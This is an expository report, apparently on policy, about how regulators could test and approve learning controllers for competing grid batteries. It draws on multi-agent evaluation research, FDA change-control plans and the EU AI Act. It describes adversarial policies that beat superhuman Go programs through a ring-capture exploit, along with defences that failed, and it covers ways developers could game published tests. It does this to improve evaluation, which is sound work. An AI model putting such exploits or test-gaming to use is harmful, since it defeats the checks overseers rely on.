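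The white paper's own source for the crash does not fit its argument well. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined transaction records from the futures market and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This is evidence against their programs having adapted to one another during the crash. The programs' existing rules may still have made the fall worse under unusual selling pressure.

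The crash therefore shows how separately designed programs can together produce an outcome nobody had planned, as the three controllers that drew on one reserve did. It is a poor example of co-adaptation. Regulators could, at least in principle, have looked for it without a theory of learning, by freezing the traders' actual programs, connecting them in one simulator and adding a very large seller.

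## How can adapting agents be put into the test?

Connecting everyone's real controllers in one simulator shows how today's policies interact, but not how they will change once the applicant's battery starts trading. To find that out, a tester has to vary the rivals' behaviour. The tester can prepare a varied set of co-players in advance, combine controllers from separate training runs, train a co-player against the applicant, or let all the controllers learn together. From first to last, these methods give the co-players more freedom to react and generally require more resources.

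### Background populations

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) build each test scenario from a substrate and a background population of co-players. The substrate is the physical part of the world, such as the map, the objects and the rules of movement. Designers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents meet the background population only in the test, where they can't learn. Because the agents already know the substrate, a low score suggests that they have trouble with unfamiliar co-players.

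The designers train these co-players too. They decide on a behaviour, choose a reward that should produce it, and run 10 to 30 episodes to check that it does. For more complicated behaviour, they link several trained skills with a short program. In the game Clean Up, for example, berries grow poorly if the river gets dirty, and one co-player cleans only while others do. A battery regulator could build a similar co-player, such as the earlier rival that moves to nine o'clock once the price at six falls below 130 dollars.

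The tested agents may be a minority among unfamiliar agents, as the applicant's would be, or a majority. Testers can also fill every role with copies of one policy to see what happens if every agent behaves that way. This test needs no information about rivals, and it would have exposed the earlier failure in which controllers with the same response used up the grid's reserve.

The 2021 suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and some agents with high training scores did badly in the tests. In Stag Hunt, players gain by cooperating but risk losing out if their partner doesn't. Agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as selfish ones. In the tests, the group-reward agents scored closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and the unfamiliar co-players exploited them.

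*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and added roles so that players can differ in what they observe and what they can do. In one cooking scenario, an agent that acted at random did better than every trained agent, because the trained agents got in the way of their competent co-players and it did not.

Melting Pot's scoring would need changes before a regulator could use it. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. In a game called Coins, random play did so badly that all the trained agents looked good, although none had learned to cooperate. The main score also counts only the tested agents' own reward. A battery regulator would care more about the effect on everyone else, which Melting Pot treats as a secondary measure, and would want to know the actual number of overloads.

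Franco-Vivo's 2025 pedestrian study applied a similar idea to safety testing, but every group consisted of a single type. Six types can form 252 different groups of five, and the study tested only six of them.

A background population is easy to reuse once built, and a regulator can test several applicants against the same one. But the population contains only behaviour that a designer thought of or that a training run happened to produce.

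### Cross-play

In cross-play, the tester trains several groups of agents separately and then forms new groups with members from each. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to explain why the new groups can score differently from the original ones. Two players each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point every time. Agents from separate runs usually settle on different levers, and two agents that have not trained together and pick among the nine at random average about 0.11 points. They would do better if both chose the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one that both can single out.

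Hu and colleagues then measured the gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The researchers took SAD, the leading training method for the game at the time, and trained 12 agents with each of four versions of it, using four network designs with three random seeds each. Every pair of agents played 10,000 games.

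| Training method | Average score, trained together | Average score, trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about 24 in the second-to-last column, so the last column could not have been predicted from those scores. Agents that train together develop private conventions. One SAD agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard a card, and a partner from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play one. Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each player during training, so the players can't build conventions on any particular colour.

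The improvement carried over to people in a small trial, where twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an agent trained in the ordinary way. More players seem to make the problem worse. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that three Other-Play agents scored 23.98 when trained together and 17.36 when each came from a different run, a wider gap than with two players.

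The agents in such experiments usually share most of their code, whereas separate companies would write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They wrote 22 implementations of Other-Play that differed in technical details, trained eight agents with each, and discarded the 11 implementations that did poorly even among agents trained together. When agents from the same implementation but different seeds played the game Yokai together, they averaged 4.89 points, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. Different seeds were therefore a good substitute for different code, though the test covered only one game and one method. Every implementation also used that same method, whereas six competing battery companies would not agree on one.

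Controllers for competing batteries can also develop conventions. Suppose every training run ends with three controllers selling at six o'clock and three at nine, and chance decides which controllers sell at which hour. Within a run, the line never carries more than 60 megawatts of battery power. If the tester takes one controller from each of six runs, all six will sell at the same hour in one combination out of 32 on average, sending 120 megawatts down a line that can carry 100.

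Cross-play with frozen policies can show that this group overloads the line every evening, but not whether the owners' software would learn to avoid the overload after a week or make it worse.

### Training a co-player against the applicant

The tester can instead freeze the applicant's controller, put a learning agent in a rival's seat and let it practise. When the learner stops improving, the tester measures the failure rate with the trained co-player in place. If $\hat{\pi}_{-i}$ stands for the co-players' policies after this training, then

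$$F(\pi_i, \hat{\pi}_{-i}) \le \max_{\pi_{-i}} F(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

The measured rate is thus a lower limit on the worst case, because training may not have found the most harmful policy.

This method has exposed serious weaknesses in programs that play the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponents could query KataGo's neural network but not inspect it. One of them won over 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, and training it took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. It plays badly by ordinary standards, and amateurs beat it. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually detects the danger very late, often only one move before the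 capture. A background population of strong players would probably not have included such an opponent.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, used by KataGo's developers, was to add examples of the ring attack to its training. A retrained opponent still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version used very deep look-ahead. The second was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, which produced a program that beat nearly all its earlier opponents. A new opponent, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program, then won 81 percent of games against it when the program used moderate look-ahead. The third was to build a program on a different type of neural network. An opponent adapted to that program won 78 percent of their games.

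The defended programs coped well with the particular opponents they had trained against. A regulator who kept one trained co-player as a standard test would risk approving controllers that had only learned to handle that co-player. The tester has to train a new co-player after every repair.

In Go, one player's loss is the other's gain, so the opponent's goal is obvious, but on the battery grid the tester has to choose it. Suppose the applicant and four frozen stand-ins all sell at six o'clock, which brings the line to its limit of 100 megawatts. A sixth controller that learns to maximise its revenue would sell at nine for 2,400 dollars. One that learns to cause overloads would sell at six for 1,600 dollars and push the flow to 120 megawatts.

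The harmful response could be realistic even though it costs its owner 800 dollars an evening. It lowers the price at six by 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, so a company that buys more than 40 megawatt-hours at that hour for its own customers would save more than it loses. The tester should train co-players with both goals and report how much revenue the harmful response loses.

### Letting every controller learn

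In a joint-learning test, all the rival controllers learn at the same time. This allows for cycles or collusion that arise when several controllers adapt to one another, which a test with a single learner and frozen rivals can't reproduce. The tester may freeze the applicant's policy or let it learn too, depending on whether the company intends it to keep learning on the grid. Each run begins with different initial policies and random numbers. The tester records overloads throughout the run, because the controllers may do damage long before their behavior settles.

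The average over all runs can be misleading. In the earlier market with a weak local line, 4 of the 35 equilibria overload that line every evening, and the other 31 never do. If each run is equally likely to end in any of the 35, the average failure rate is about 11 percent, a rate that no individual grid has. The tester therefore has to report the whole distribution of failure rates across runs.

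Finding even one of the bad outcomes takes a fair number of runs. Eight runs have a 38 percent chance of missing all four of those equilibria, and it takes 25 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. Published experiments often use fewer. Leibo and colleagues trained each kind of agent once per game, and Agapiou and colleagues did so three times. Wolski and colleagues trained eight agents per implementation because cross-play scores tended to cluster around several values. Each agent took up to nine hours to train on a graphics processor (GPU). At nine hours each, 25 runs would take 225 hours, and repeating them for three learning speeds in four situations would take 2,700 hours.

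The learning speeds matter because, in the earlier model with two selling times, a tester who assumed slow learning would see a stable market in every run and miss the overloads that fast learners cause.

Training an opponent against a frozen applicant is still needed alongside joint learning, as the Go results show. KataGo learned through self-play, a simple form of joint learning, and its weakness remained. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly the cause, since an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may do little to encourage exploration of unusual positions. A dedicated opponent is trained to find harm that would rarely arise from the behavior controllers tend to settle into during joint learning.

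### Searching situations and co-players together

All these methods need situations to run in, and a co-player may be dangerous in only some of them. For example, a line outage may cause an overload when the rivals sell at six but not when they sell at nine. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, automate the search for such situations with a method called MADRID. They used it to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play simulated football.

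MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball. It combines these with 51 reference policies, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in players, which gives 8,160 slots. The search takes a stored situation, shifts the ball and players slightly at random, and estimates the regret

$$V(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V(\pi_T, \pi_T).$$

Here $V$ is the average result for the team named first, with 1 for a goal scored, −1 for a goal conceded and 0 for neither. The reference policy $\pi_R$ plays against TiZero, $\pi_T$, and TiZero also plays against itself from the same position. A large difference means the reference policy handled the situation better than TiZero. The software keeps the situation with the highest regret in each slot.

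The search found that weaker policies could outperform TiZero in various positions. TiZero was ineffective near the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly and sometimes scored own goals. The true regret could be larger, because the best possible policy might do better than any of the 51. Individual estimates can also be high by chance, because each averages only four repetitions and the search keeps the highest ones. A tester should therefore rerun the stored situations with new random numbers.

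The applicant's count of added overloads is already a kind of regret, with the scheduling program as the reference policy. A version of MADRID for batteries could sort situations by demand and wind output, vary the other factors slightly, and keep the situations in which the learned controller does worst relative to the scheduling program.

*MAESTRO* (2023) uses a related search during training. A generator produces new environments, and the software estimates the learner's regret in each one against a co-player from a growing population. It saves the pairs of environment and co-player with the highest regret for further practice. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that each co-player has its own store of environments, so the method can track which environments are difficult against which co-player. At a Nash equilibrium, the learner's policy has the smallest possible maximum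 regret. However, the method is designed for two players with directly opposed interests. For six batteries that share some interests and may never reach an equilibrium, a company could still use the search but couldn't rely on the guarantee.

### Counting the mixes

Suppose the tester recognises eight types of co-player: a fixed timetable, a scheduling program, a copy of the applicant's controller, three policies from separate training runs, one policy that punishes price cuts, and one trained against the applicant. If only the number of each type matters, the five rival seats allow

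$$\binom{8+5-1}{5} = 792$$

mixes. Crossed with the 15,625 situations in the applicant's table, they make 12,375,000 cells. If the tester uses only the 25 situations that include every pair of conditions, 19,800 cells remain. At one run per cell, that is about a third more than the 15,000 runs in the applicant's original plan.

Reducing the situations to 25 leaves out four-fifths of the possible sets of three conditions. As a result, the controller's earlier flaw, which required peak demand, no wind and a nearly empty battery, would go undetected in all 19,800 runs.

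The tester can fix part of this without running more tests by giving different mixes different situations. In the earlier formula for the 25 tests, adding a separately chosen fixed number from 0 to 4 to each of the last four levels produces another set of 25 that also includes every pair. There are 625 such sets, and together they contain each of the 15,625 situations exactly once. With 792 mixes, the tester can use all 625 sets, so every situation occurs with at least one mix. This would expose the flaw if it doesn't depend on the rivals. If the flaw appears only with one mix, the tests still have just a one-in-five chance of including it.

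The figure of 792 also assumes that the seats are interchangeable. If a weak local line serves three of the rivals, it matters which types fill those three seats. There are 120 ways to fill them and 36 ways to fill the other two, which gives 4,320 mixes. With 25 situations for each mix, there are 108,000 cells.

Some mixes also matter more than others. In the earlier reserve example, the failure required two rivals that responded the same way as the applicant. Of the 792 mixes, 120 contain at least two copies of the applicant's controller. If several companies buy their software from one supplier, such mixes could be far more common on the real grid than in a test that weights all mixes equally.

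### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the tester trains 60 co-players against the applicant, each from a new random start, and none of them causes an added overload. By the 3/n limit, the tester can be 95 percent confident that another search of the same kind would succeed less than 5 percent of the time. Harmful responses could still exist, and a different kind of search might find one every time.

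Tseng and colleagues ran into this problem with the program that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence. One new opponent trained for 1,401 GPU-days and still won only 4 percent of games when the program examined about 4,096 positions per move. Another opponent, which had used more computation, won 42 percent even when the program examined about 65,536. Judged by the first opponent alone, deeper look-ahead would have seemed a good defence. Three of the earlier rounds had also ended with weak opponents. The researchers concluded that those opponents had got stuck in training, since the final opponent could beat the same versions of the program.

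Something similar happened in Melting Pot, where Agapiou and colleagues trained agents directly on individual test scenarios for a billion steps to estimate the highest possible scores. In five scenarios based on rock-paper-scissors, the trained agent did no better than random play. Agents trained there with a different learning algorithm achieved strong results.

A defender of these tests could reply that a regulator doesn't need proof that no harmful response exists. Safes are rated by how long they resist a skilled team with specified tools, and buyers find the ratings useful although every safe can be opened. Tseng and colleagues propose a comparable measure, training-compute robustness, the amount of computation needed to train an opponent that beats the program. Their defences increased the computation needed for attacks, though none stopped attacks altogether.

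The reply is convincing if the searches are comparable. "No harmful co-player found in 1,000 GPU-hours" means little unless the report also gives the learning algorithm, the co-player's reward, the starting points, and the co-player's access to the applicant's controller. The tester should also plant a known flaw, as with adaptive stress testing, and report how long the search takes to find it. If two applicants' controllers go through the same procedure and only one fails, the regulator has learned something useful about both.

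The regulator still has to decide how much searching is enough. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. A billion training steps correspond to roughly 9,500 years of such decisions, so a simulated search can easily exceed the experience any rival gains on the live grid. However, rivals can train in simulators too, and they may not need access to the applicant's exact controller. Wang and colleagues found that their opponent, trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program. After studying that opponent's games, a human expert learned to beat both programs without help from a computer.

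## What can an approval cover if learning continues?

Even a long search for harmful co-players covers only the market as it was on the day of the test. An approval has to last for months or years, and the applicant and its rivals may all retrain their agents in that time. The regulator therefore has to decide exactly what it is approving.

| What the regulator approves | Evidence it needs | What puts the evidence out of date |
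|---|---|---|
| A frozen policy | Tests of one policy file | A change in the rivals or the grid |
| A policy that may change within stated limits | Tests of the first version, and a test that every later version must pass | A change in the rivals or the grid, or an update outside the limits |
| The learning procedure | Tests of many policies that the procedure produces | A change in the markets the procedure learns from |
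| Any policy behind a separate safety mechanism | Proof or tests of the mechanism | A change in the grid's limits or in the number of batteries |

Approving the learning procedure is the most ambitious choice, because the regulator accepts in advance whatever the software learns. Each training run then counts as a single test. By the 3/n limit, the company needs 300 training runs without an unsafe result to show that fewer than 1 percent of runs produce one. Testing each resulting policy in 3,000 environments requires 900,000 environments in total.

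The training runs also have to resemble the learning that will happen on the grid. Jang and colleagues list non-stationary training as one condition that breaks the guarantee behind their certificate. Training on a live grid is non-stationary because each version of the controller learns from a market that earlier versions have changed. Approving the procedure for six competing learners does not seem possible for now.

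### A frozen controller among changing ones

Freezing the applicant's controller fixes its policy $\pi_i$, but the failure rate $F(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ also depends on the co-players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, which can still change. The approval should therefore record which co-players the tester used, and when.

A later approval can change $\pi_{-i}$. In the earlier reserve example, three approvals that were each sound separately exhausted the reserve together. To avoid this, the regulator has to review every earlier approval whenever it grants a new one, which means 15 reviews for six approvals in sequence. If all six companies then update their controllers every month, the 72 updates a year each affect five other companies and require 360 reviews in total. One joint simulation of all six current policies can replace five separate reviews, provided the tester has all six policy files.

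The regulator also needs a rule for what happens when the joint simulation fails. If it always refuses the newcomer, the companies that came first keep the grid's spare capacity permanently. If it withdraws old approvals, no company can rely on its approval. It is better to write the rule into every approval from the start, for example by giving each battery a share of the reserve that shrinks by a known formula as others connect.

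### Changes approved in advance

American medical-device law already lets the FDA approve changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer normally needs a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety. Under a section that Congress added to Title 21 of the U.S. Code in 2022, the manufacturer can skip that application if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA approved as part of the device's application.

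The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the 2025 edition keeps them. The first part describes each planned change. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The battery company's plan might look like this.

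| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Monthly retraining on new price and demand records, with the same inputs, reward and 20-megawatt limit |
| Protocol | 3,000 newly drawn environments with up-to-date stand-ins; comparison with the original and the latest version |
| If an update fails | Record the failure and keep the current version |
| Impact assessment | Expected effect of twelve updates together |

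The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the previous version and the original, because small increases can add up. If each update may raise the overload rate by 0.02 percentage points over the previous version, twelve updates in a year can raise it by 0.24 points even though each one passed. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original keeps the total rise to 0.02 points.

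In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer of patient-monitoring software has an approved plan to retrain it for fewer false alarms, as long as it detects instability almost as reliably as the original. In one version, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no test for it.

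Here the boundary depends partly on what the manufacturer wants to claim, which is a weakness for a battery regulator. A controller could learn to punish rivals for cutting prices without any change in what the company claims. The battery plan would have to include a test for this behaviour, such as the forced price cut described earlier.

The guidance covers software that installs its own updates, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency says it will consider plans for such software and suggests that manufacturers set guardrails for the updates. It also recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, which is hard to reconcile with open-ended learning.

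There is little practical experience so far. When the FDA issued the 2024 text, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms couldn't adapt. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter which found that most AI device manufacturers do not use these plans.

The statute also requires the device to remain safe and effective without any of the planned changes. This is reasonable for a medical device, because an ultrasound program doesn't usually become dangerous when a competitor updates its own. But a battery controller can become unsafe when its rivals adapt, and the applicant may then have to update it to keep the grid safe. The FDA's model therefore works for the applicant's own changes but doesn't cover changes in co-players. A battery regulator could borrow the three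 parts and add a requirement to test each update, and periodically the unchanged version, against the controllers then on the grid.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies a similar idea to systems it classes as high-risk. A provider (the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) has to assess such a system before it goes on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

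The Act does not say how narrow the description must be. A description such as "The controller adjusts its bids to market conditions" could cover almost anything the applicant's software might learn. The FDA can reject a plan that vague before the product is sold.

In most of the Act's high-risk categories, including critical infrastructure, no outside body has that opportunity. The provider assesses the system itself, under a procedure called internal control. Public authorities can inspect the documents and the system later, but they do not approve the system beforehand. The battery regulator would therefore receive a company's own declaration. To refuse a controller, it would need powers from other law, such as grid connection rules.

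It is also doubtful whether the applicant's controller is high-risk. In the 2024 text, the category covers AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The Act's introduction describes such components as ones that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the system doesn't need to function. A learned monitor that disconnects batteries to save a power line fits this description better than a controller that earns money by trading. However, the Act's general definition includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, as a failure of the trading controller might.

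The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The duties for listed uses such as electricity supply now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already under EU safety law start on 2 August 2028.

One of the postponed duties requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A similar feedback loop occurs in the battery market, where a controller learns from prices that its own sales have moved. Another postponed duty requires providers to monitor their systems in use and, "where relevant", analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This is closer to the battery regulator's problem than anything in the FDA's plans, but the provider does the analysis after the system has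 entered service and may not have access to its rivals' software.

### A cap on how fast output may change

A runtime shield is a separate mechanism that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any action that breaks a rule. Take the rule that a battery may change its output by at most $\rho = 2$ megawatts per minute. If $u_t$ is the output now and $w$ is the output the controller requests for the next minute, the shield sets

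$$u_{t+1} = \min\big(u_t + \rho,\; \max(u_t - \rho,\; w)\big).$$

Switching from discharging at 20 megawatts to charging at 20 then takes 20 minutes. The formula holds for any request $w$, so the guarantee also covers a policy that is still learning. The regulator can examine the shield once, which is much less work than examining every version of the controller.

The formula is incomplete, because a battery that runs out of charge at full output stops at once, whatever the shield permits. Slowing down from output $u$ at rate $\rho$ takes $u/\rho$ minutes at an average output of $u/2$, so the battery needs a stored energy of

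$$\frac{u^2}{2\rho} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 2} = 100 \text{ megawatt-minutes},$$

or about 1.7 megawatt-hours. The shield has to begin reducing output while that much charge remains. When the battery is charging, the shield needs the same amount of empty room.

With six shielded batteries, the combined output changes by at most 12 megawatts per minute. This protects the grid only under several conditions:

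- All six batteries have a working shield, which their owners can't switch off.
- The grid can absorb a change of 12 megawatts per minute on top of changes in wind and demand.
- A seventh battery receives part of the existing 12 megawatts, so that the total stays the same.
- Each shield measures its battery's output correctly and acts in time.
- No other safety rule requires a faster change.

The last condition is hard to meet. The earlier rule for preventing overloads required a battery to remove 20 megawatts within 30 seconds, but a shield with the 2-megawatt cap would let it remove only one in that time. The regulator could exempt emergency cuts from the cap, but then all six batteries might again respond to the same overload. The exemption is safe only if one signal from the grid operator determines which battery cuts its output and by how much.

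Limiting how fast batteries change their output does not limit how much they change it. Six batteries that switch slowly from discharging to charging still use up the 100-megawatt reserve in a little over eight minutes, unless other power plants or new prices respond in the meantime. They can also raise their output gradually until 120 megawatts flow through a line built for 100. No battery can detect this overload from its own output, so either the regulator gives each battery a fixed share of the line's capacity, or a central shield monitors all six.

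*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2023) derives such rules for several learning agents at once. The method formally verifies a simplified model of the agents and their shared environment, then uses the result to constrain what the agents may do during and after learning. In three navigation case studies, the resulting policies met strict safety requirements. The guarantee depends on the model. One extension of the method adapts the constraints when the environment changes, and a regulator who permits it has to approve how the constraints change as well as the constraints themselves.

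Some shields hand control to a conventional program instead of correcting single actions. Jang and colleagues tested an established type of predictive controller as the fallback and tightened its constraints by 15 percent to leave a margin. On the battery grid, one storm might trigger all six fallbacks in the same minute, so the tester should also simulate all six switching together.

### Limits on total exposure

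The ring-fence that Gilbert and colleagues proposed limits the total damage from all failures combined, including shield failures. On the battery grid, the earlier condition $\sum_i s_i \le R$, where $R$ is the reserve, must hold for the largest shift $s_i$ that each battery under a learned controller can physically make. With a reserve of 100 megawatts and a possible shift of 40 megawatts per battery, two of the six batteries could run learned controllers at full size while the other four kept to fixed timetables. The limit should be in the hardware of the grid connection, because a limit in the controller's software may fail along with the controller.

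The regulator should add up exposure by supplier as well as limiting it for each company. A supplier might sell the same controller to six companies, and one flaw would then affect all six batteries at once.

Exposure includes money, as the earlier price example shows. A battery that holds back 20 megawatts at six o'clock raises the price by 20 dollars per megawatt-hour. If the region buys 1,000 megawatt-hours in that hour, customers pay an extra 20,000 dollars, several times what the battery could have earned. A cap of five megawatts would reduce the extra cost to 5,000 dollars.

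The regulator can raise a cap in steps and treat each step as an experiment. In the earlier model, for example, three rivals move from six o'clock to nine once the price at six falls below 130 dollars.

| Applicant's cap (megawatts) | Price at six (dollars) | Rivals' output at nine the next day (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 135 | 40 |
| 10 | 130 | 40 |
| 15 | 125 | 100 |

The reaction appears only at the third step, when the rivals bring the line exactly to its limit. The regulator can then return the applicant to ten megawatts and examine what happened. Steps like these reveal large reactions, but they can't establish that failures are rare. Even 300 days without an overload would show only that overloads occur on fewer than 1 percent of days, and the rivals may have retrained several times by then.

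### When to test again

The regulator could retest on fixed dates and also whenever certain triggers are met, since an important change may come the day after a scheduled test. The company and the grid operator should be able to check these triggers from ordinary records. A Reward Report would also need revision whenever a trigger is met. The thresholds below are invented examples.

| Trigger | Threshold | What to rerun |
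|---|---|---|
| New operator | New batteries totalling five megawatts or more | Joint simulation with the newcomers' policies |
| Growth of the market | Batteries total 140 megawatts, up from 120 | Joint-learning test at the new size |
| Change in market share | More copies of one controller than any test included | Tests with that many copies |
| Conditions outside the tested range | A combination of conditions that no test covered | Tests of that combination and its neighbours |
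| Rivals' behaviour outside the tested range | Four or more rivals sell in the same hour on six of 30 evenings | All tests, with updated stand-ins |

A retest has to be triggered early enough to finish before the market becomes unstable. In the earlier model with two selling times, that happens when $a$ exceeds 8. If $a$ is 6 with 120 megawatts of batteries, it reaches 8 at 160 megawatts. If battery capacity grows by ten megawatts a month and a retest takes two months, the retest has to start by the time capacity reaches 140 megawatts.

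A monitor has to check combinations of factors to recognise unfamiliar conditions, because each factor can be within its own limits even when no test resembled the combination. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) describe such a monitor for automated parking. They trace hazards back to measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed, and link these in a network of probabilities. As the car drives, the monitor estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

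They also let software learn the limits of safe operation from simulated drives. Two of the learned rules, as printed, contradict each other. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one excludes all speeds above 43.79 kilometres per hour, while the other allows speeds above 56.64 if rainfall is at most 1.84 centimetres an hour. An engineer should therefore check learned limits before a retest depends on them.

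The threshold for the rivals' behaviour is six evenings in 30 on which four or more of them sell in the same hour. Suppose four or more stand-ins did so on 5 percent of simulated evenings. If the real rivals do the same, the probability of reaching the threshold in a given month is about 0.3 percent, so monthly checks raise a false alarm in about 4 percent of years. If the true rate has risen to 30 percent, one month's check detects it with a probability of about 92 percent. A threshold of five evenings would detect more changes, but it would raise a false alarm in about 17 percent of years. These figures assume that evenings are independent, which would not hold during a week of storms.

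The behavioural trigger, like the monitoring duties in driving law, takes effect only after the public has been exposed. The regulator can reduce the harm by lowering the applicant's cap until the retest is complete.

### What frequent retesting costs

A company that updates its controller weekly has 52 chances a year to get a bad version through the test by luck, which is the same problem as submitting whichever of 20 controllers passes. To keep the chance that any bad version passes during the year at 5 percent, each test of the 0.1 percent limit needs about 6,950 environments without a failure instead of 3,000.

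Computing time is probably the smaller part of the burden. The tests should use environments that the engineers haven't seen, and the applicant's table has only 14,625 combinations outside the training set. Weekly tests of that size would use them up in about two weeks. The tester would then have to draw values between the listed levels. Someone also has to update the stand-ins and review the results.

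A simple model balances these costs against the harm from outdated evidence. Let a retest cost $C$, let the evidence go out of date $\lambda$ times a month on average, and let each undetected case cost the public $h$ a month. With a retest every $T$ months, a problem lasts about $T/2$ months before anyone finds it. The monthly cost is then

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda h}}.$$

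With invented values of 50,000 dollars for a retest, one change every 20 months and 100,000 dollars of harm a month, the best interval between retests is about four and a half months. If the rivals retrain four times as often, the interval halves. If triggers catch half of the changes immediately, it lengthens to a little over six months. A regulator would have to guess $\lambda$ and $h$, and a single blackout could cost far more than these figures. But the formula at least shows how the interval should change in a faster market.

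Delaying an update for a retest can also lose money and leave the grid less safe. The applicant earns 800 dollars less each evening when all six batteries sell at six o'clock than it could at nine, so a frozen policy that keeps selling at six during a two-month retest loses about 48,000 dollars. It also keeps 120 megawatts on a line that can carry 100. The updated policy would bring the flow down to the limit.

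The regulator could let a company immediately reduce its battery's output or hand over control to the scheduling program and report the change afterwards, but require a test before any update that uses more of the line or the reserve. Returning to an earlier version of the learned controller should also require a test, because that version was tested with co-players that may since have changed. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider a plan for such a rollback, which makes sense for a device whose surroundings have stayed much the same.

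## Who should write and run the tests?

Each time a controller is tested, someone has to choose the scenarios and decide what counts as a pass. Gilbert and colleagues would have the designer specify the simulated environments and the regulator validate the results. The designer knows the controller best, but it also profits if the controller passes.

The white paper offers some protection against this conflict. It says regulators would need to see the set-ups a designer considered and rejected, as well as the ones the designer used. If the applicant built 400 environments and reported results for 300, the regulator could check whether the applicant's controller had overloaded a line in the 100 it left out. Gilbert and colleagues also hope algorithm designers will become more like civil engineers, whose credentials public authorities can certify. An engineer who could lose a licence has a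 reason to report bad results, but can't report results for scenarios nobody at the company thought to test.

Other bodies could write and run the tests instead.

| Who writes and runs the tests | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Cost | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer | Knows its controller well and its rivals poorly | Profits from a pass | Low for the public | Liable for false statements, if somebody checks them |
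| The regulator | Knows the harms and the law, but must hire simulation engineers | May be too strict, because it gets the blame for failures | Public money to build and update the tests | Courts and legislators can review its decisions |
| An independent laboratory | Specialises in testing, but may not know the local grid | Depends on who chooses and pays it | A fee for each test | Can lose its accreditation |
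| The grid operator or an exchange, with a shared simulator | Has the best model of the system | Has its own commercial or operational interests | High to build, lower for each test | Depends on its legal duties |

A laboratory that the applicant chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, since a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere next time. The regulator can weaken this incentive by choosing the laboratory and paying it from a common fund. A grid operator that runs the tests is more likely to be too strict, because people blame it for blackouts but rarely for keeping a useful battery off the grid. An exchange that earns a fee on every trade may be too lenient.

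### How a published test loses its value

Suppose the regulator publishes 300 environments, and the applicant's first controller overloads a line in nine of them, or 3 percent. The engineers can repair the underlying fault or add exceptions that apply only in those nine environments. Both versions pass all 300, but the one with exceptions still fails in about 3 percent of unpublished environments. Training on the published set can unintentionally have the same effect, as it did for the game-playing agents that did well only on familiar levels.

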